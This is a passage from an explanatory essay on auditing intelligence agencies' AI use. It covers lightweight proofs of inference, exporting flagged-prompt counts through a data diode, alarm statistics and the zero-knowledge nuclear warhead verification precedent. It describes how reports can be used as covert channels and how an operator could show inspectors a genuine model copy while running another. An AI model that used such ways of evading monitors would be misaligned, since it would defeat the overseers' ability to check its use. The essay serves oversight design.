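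Methods that need less computation provide weaker proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses a Merkle tree to commit to the model's internal calculations, then opens only part of the tree for checking. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, while an earlier full proof for a 7-billion-parameter model took 388 seconds. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) extended a related sampling method to a 70-billion-parameter model, though the result comes from a single run.

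The main difficulty for intelligence work is that these systems are built to hide the weights from a customer who knows the prompt and the reply, but an outside auditor of a classified system would usually be forbidden to see the prompt. Zero-knowledge methods can hide inputs as well, for example by referring to a prompt only through its hash, but the auditor would then know only that the right model had answered an unknown question.

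The existing tools would be more useful to a cleared inspector who can read the prompts. She could confirm that a military command was running the version of the model that testers had approved, without asking the supplier for its weights. Brundage and colleagues include this check in the second of their four audit levels.

### Sending counts out of a secret network

An agency could also keep the records on its secret network and release only a few approved numbers. A classifier on the network would score each prompt, and other software would count the prompts it flagged. Each month, an official would approve a form with fixed fields for these totals. The form would leave the network through a data diode, a one-way link with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other.

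Militaries and power companies already use data diodes. But a secret network usually has its diode pointing inward, so that information can enter but not leave. A diode pointing outward would still keep intruders out, but it would not stop secrets from leaving, so the format of the report and the official's review would have to.

Even a short report can leak a secret. A number between 0 and 1,023 holds 10 bits of information, so a form with six such numbers could hold 60 bits, enough for a seven-letter name in ordinary computer text. A spy who controlled the counting software could send out an informant's surname disguised as statistics. Accurate counts could also reveal secrets, for example if targeting requests jumped just before an attack. To reduce these risks, an agency could round the figures, combine those from several units and delay publication, but each step would also make a real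 fault harder to spot.

#### What a count of alarms can tell an outsider

The hypothetical service that handles 200,000 prompts a day would raise about 1,018 alarms a day, of which only 18 would be real violations. If violations doubled, it would raise about 1,036. The number of false alarms would vary by about 32 from day to day, so nobody could detect the increase from a single day's total.

A monthly total would smooth out the daily variation but not solve the problem. If the false-alarm rate rose from 0.50 to 0.51 percent, perhaps because analysts had started work on a new country, there would be 20 more alarms a day. An outsider looking at the total couldn't tell this harmless change from a doubling of violations.

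The agency could fix this by having cleared reviewers check the alarms and report only the confirmed violations. That count would rise from 18 to 36 a day, an easily noticed increase. Its accuracy would depend on whether the reviewers were honest and had enough access to judge each case. The auditor could test the classifier by having someone on the network insert a known number of fake violations and checking how many appeared in the report.

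Outside researchers have already studied private records without seeing them. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a 2023 pilot in which researchers did this with viewing data from Dailymotion, a French video platform. Those records were commercial, and an agency would presumably demand much tighter limits on the results released to researchers.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI model summarize material that is too sensitive to share. An auditor would learn far more from a good summary than from a count, but it could also reveal a secret much more easily, and she would have to trust a second model to describe the first one accurately.

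### The precedent from nuclear arms control

Weapons inspectors worked on this kind of problem long before AI companies did. A treaty that limits warheads may require one country to show another that an object is a real warhead before dismantling it. An inspector who measures the warhead's radiation in detail may learn how to build one, but if she measures nothing, the host country could dismantle a fake and keep the weapon.

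An information barrier is a device that takes a sensitive measurement and displays only a simple result, such as a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on this approach from 1996 to 2002. The device could check, for example, whether a sealed container held more than an agreed mass of plutonium. The host feared that hidden electronics would record the weapon design, and the inspector feared that the host had rigged the light to turn green.

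In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to verify a warhead without collecting secret information about it. The host fires neutrons through the inspected object at an array of detectors. The raw counts would form a picture of the warhead's interior, so before the inspection the host secretly loads each detector with the complement of the count that a real warhead would produce.

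Suppose a real warhead lets 1,800 neutrons reach one detector and 3,100 reach another, and the agreed total is 5,000. The host preloads the first detector with about 3,200 counts and the second with about 1,900, so after the test the inspector sees about 5,000 on both. The host includes the usual random variation in the preloaded counts, so the noise in the totals is also the same everywhere. If a fake lets 2,200 neutrons reach the first detector, that detector will read about 5,400. Chance normally moves a count of 5,000 by about 71, so the inspector would notice an excess of 400.

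A dishonest host might preload the detectors so that a fake warhead passes. To prevent this, the host brings two supposedly identical sets, and the inspector randomly decides which to use on a trusted reference warhead and which on the object under test. A host who has tailored one set to the fake has a 1 in 2 chance of guessing the inspector's choice once, and a 1 in 32 chance of guessing it five times in a row.

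The 2014 paper relied on computer simulations. Two years later, Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico demonstrated the idea physically. Their detectors, in which neutrons form bubbles, had no electronics to rig, and could show whether two arrangements of metal cubes matched without revealing how the cubes were arranged. In 2018, Jayson Vavrek, Brian Henderson and Areg Danagoulian at MIT tested a different method that responds to particular isotopes. A foil of secret composition masked the signal, but the researchers could still distinguish stand-ins for real warheads from hoaxes. Neither experiment used an actual warhead.

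#### Where the comparison with software fails

An AI inspector can check that two copies of a model are identical by comparing their hashes, which is easier than the neutron measurements used to compare warheads. Both AI and arms inspectors need a trustworthy reference, though. An arms inspector might choose a warhead at random from a deployed missile, while an AI inspector needs a version of the model that someone has tested properly.

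A match is much less informative for software than for warheads. A warhead in storage will work the same way next month, but an unchanged AI model can perform worse as soon as its inputs change, as the launcher-spotting tool did in the farming district. Anyone with the files can also copy a model in minutes, so an agency could show an inspector a genuine copy and run another elsewhere. Making a spare warhead, by contrast, requires scarce nuclear material.

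The measurement is also easier to fake than in an arms inspection, where neutrons pass through the object in front of the inspector. The data that reaches a logging program comes from systems the agency controls. A treaty gives the inspector's country some leverage, because it can refuse to reduce its own arsenal, while a domestic auditor usually has to rely on the law or on the agency's willingness to adopt the tool.

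### The judgment that remains

Suppose an agency had used all of these tools when the analyst in the earlier example searched a table of phone locations. An inspector could confirm that nobody had altered the record, that the approved model had produced the answer and that the safety filter had been running. The inspector could not tell from these checks whether the analyst was tracking foreign spies or domestic dissidents.

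The inspector could ask for more facts in a form that software can check, such as the number of the court order that authorized the search. A program could confirm that the order existed and had not expired, but it couldn't establish whether the government had told the judge the truth or whether the order covered these phones. The cleared overseers would have to read the file and question the people involved.

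Judging whether a use is wise is harder still. Software in a TEE could report, without revealing any vehicles, that only 13 percent of the launcher-spotting tool's flags were right. That might be acceptable if analysts spend an hour checking each flag before anyone fires, but reckless if they spend ten seconds. A commander and the legislators who fund him would have to decide how many mistaken flags to accept for each launcher found, and what happens to the farmers in the meantime.
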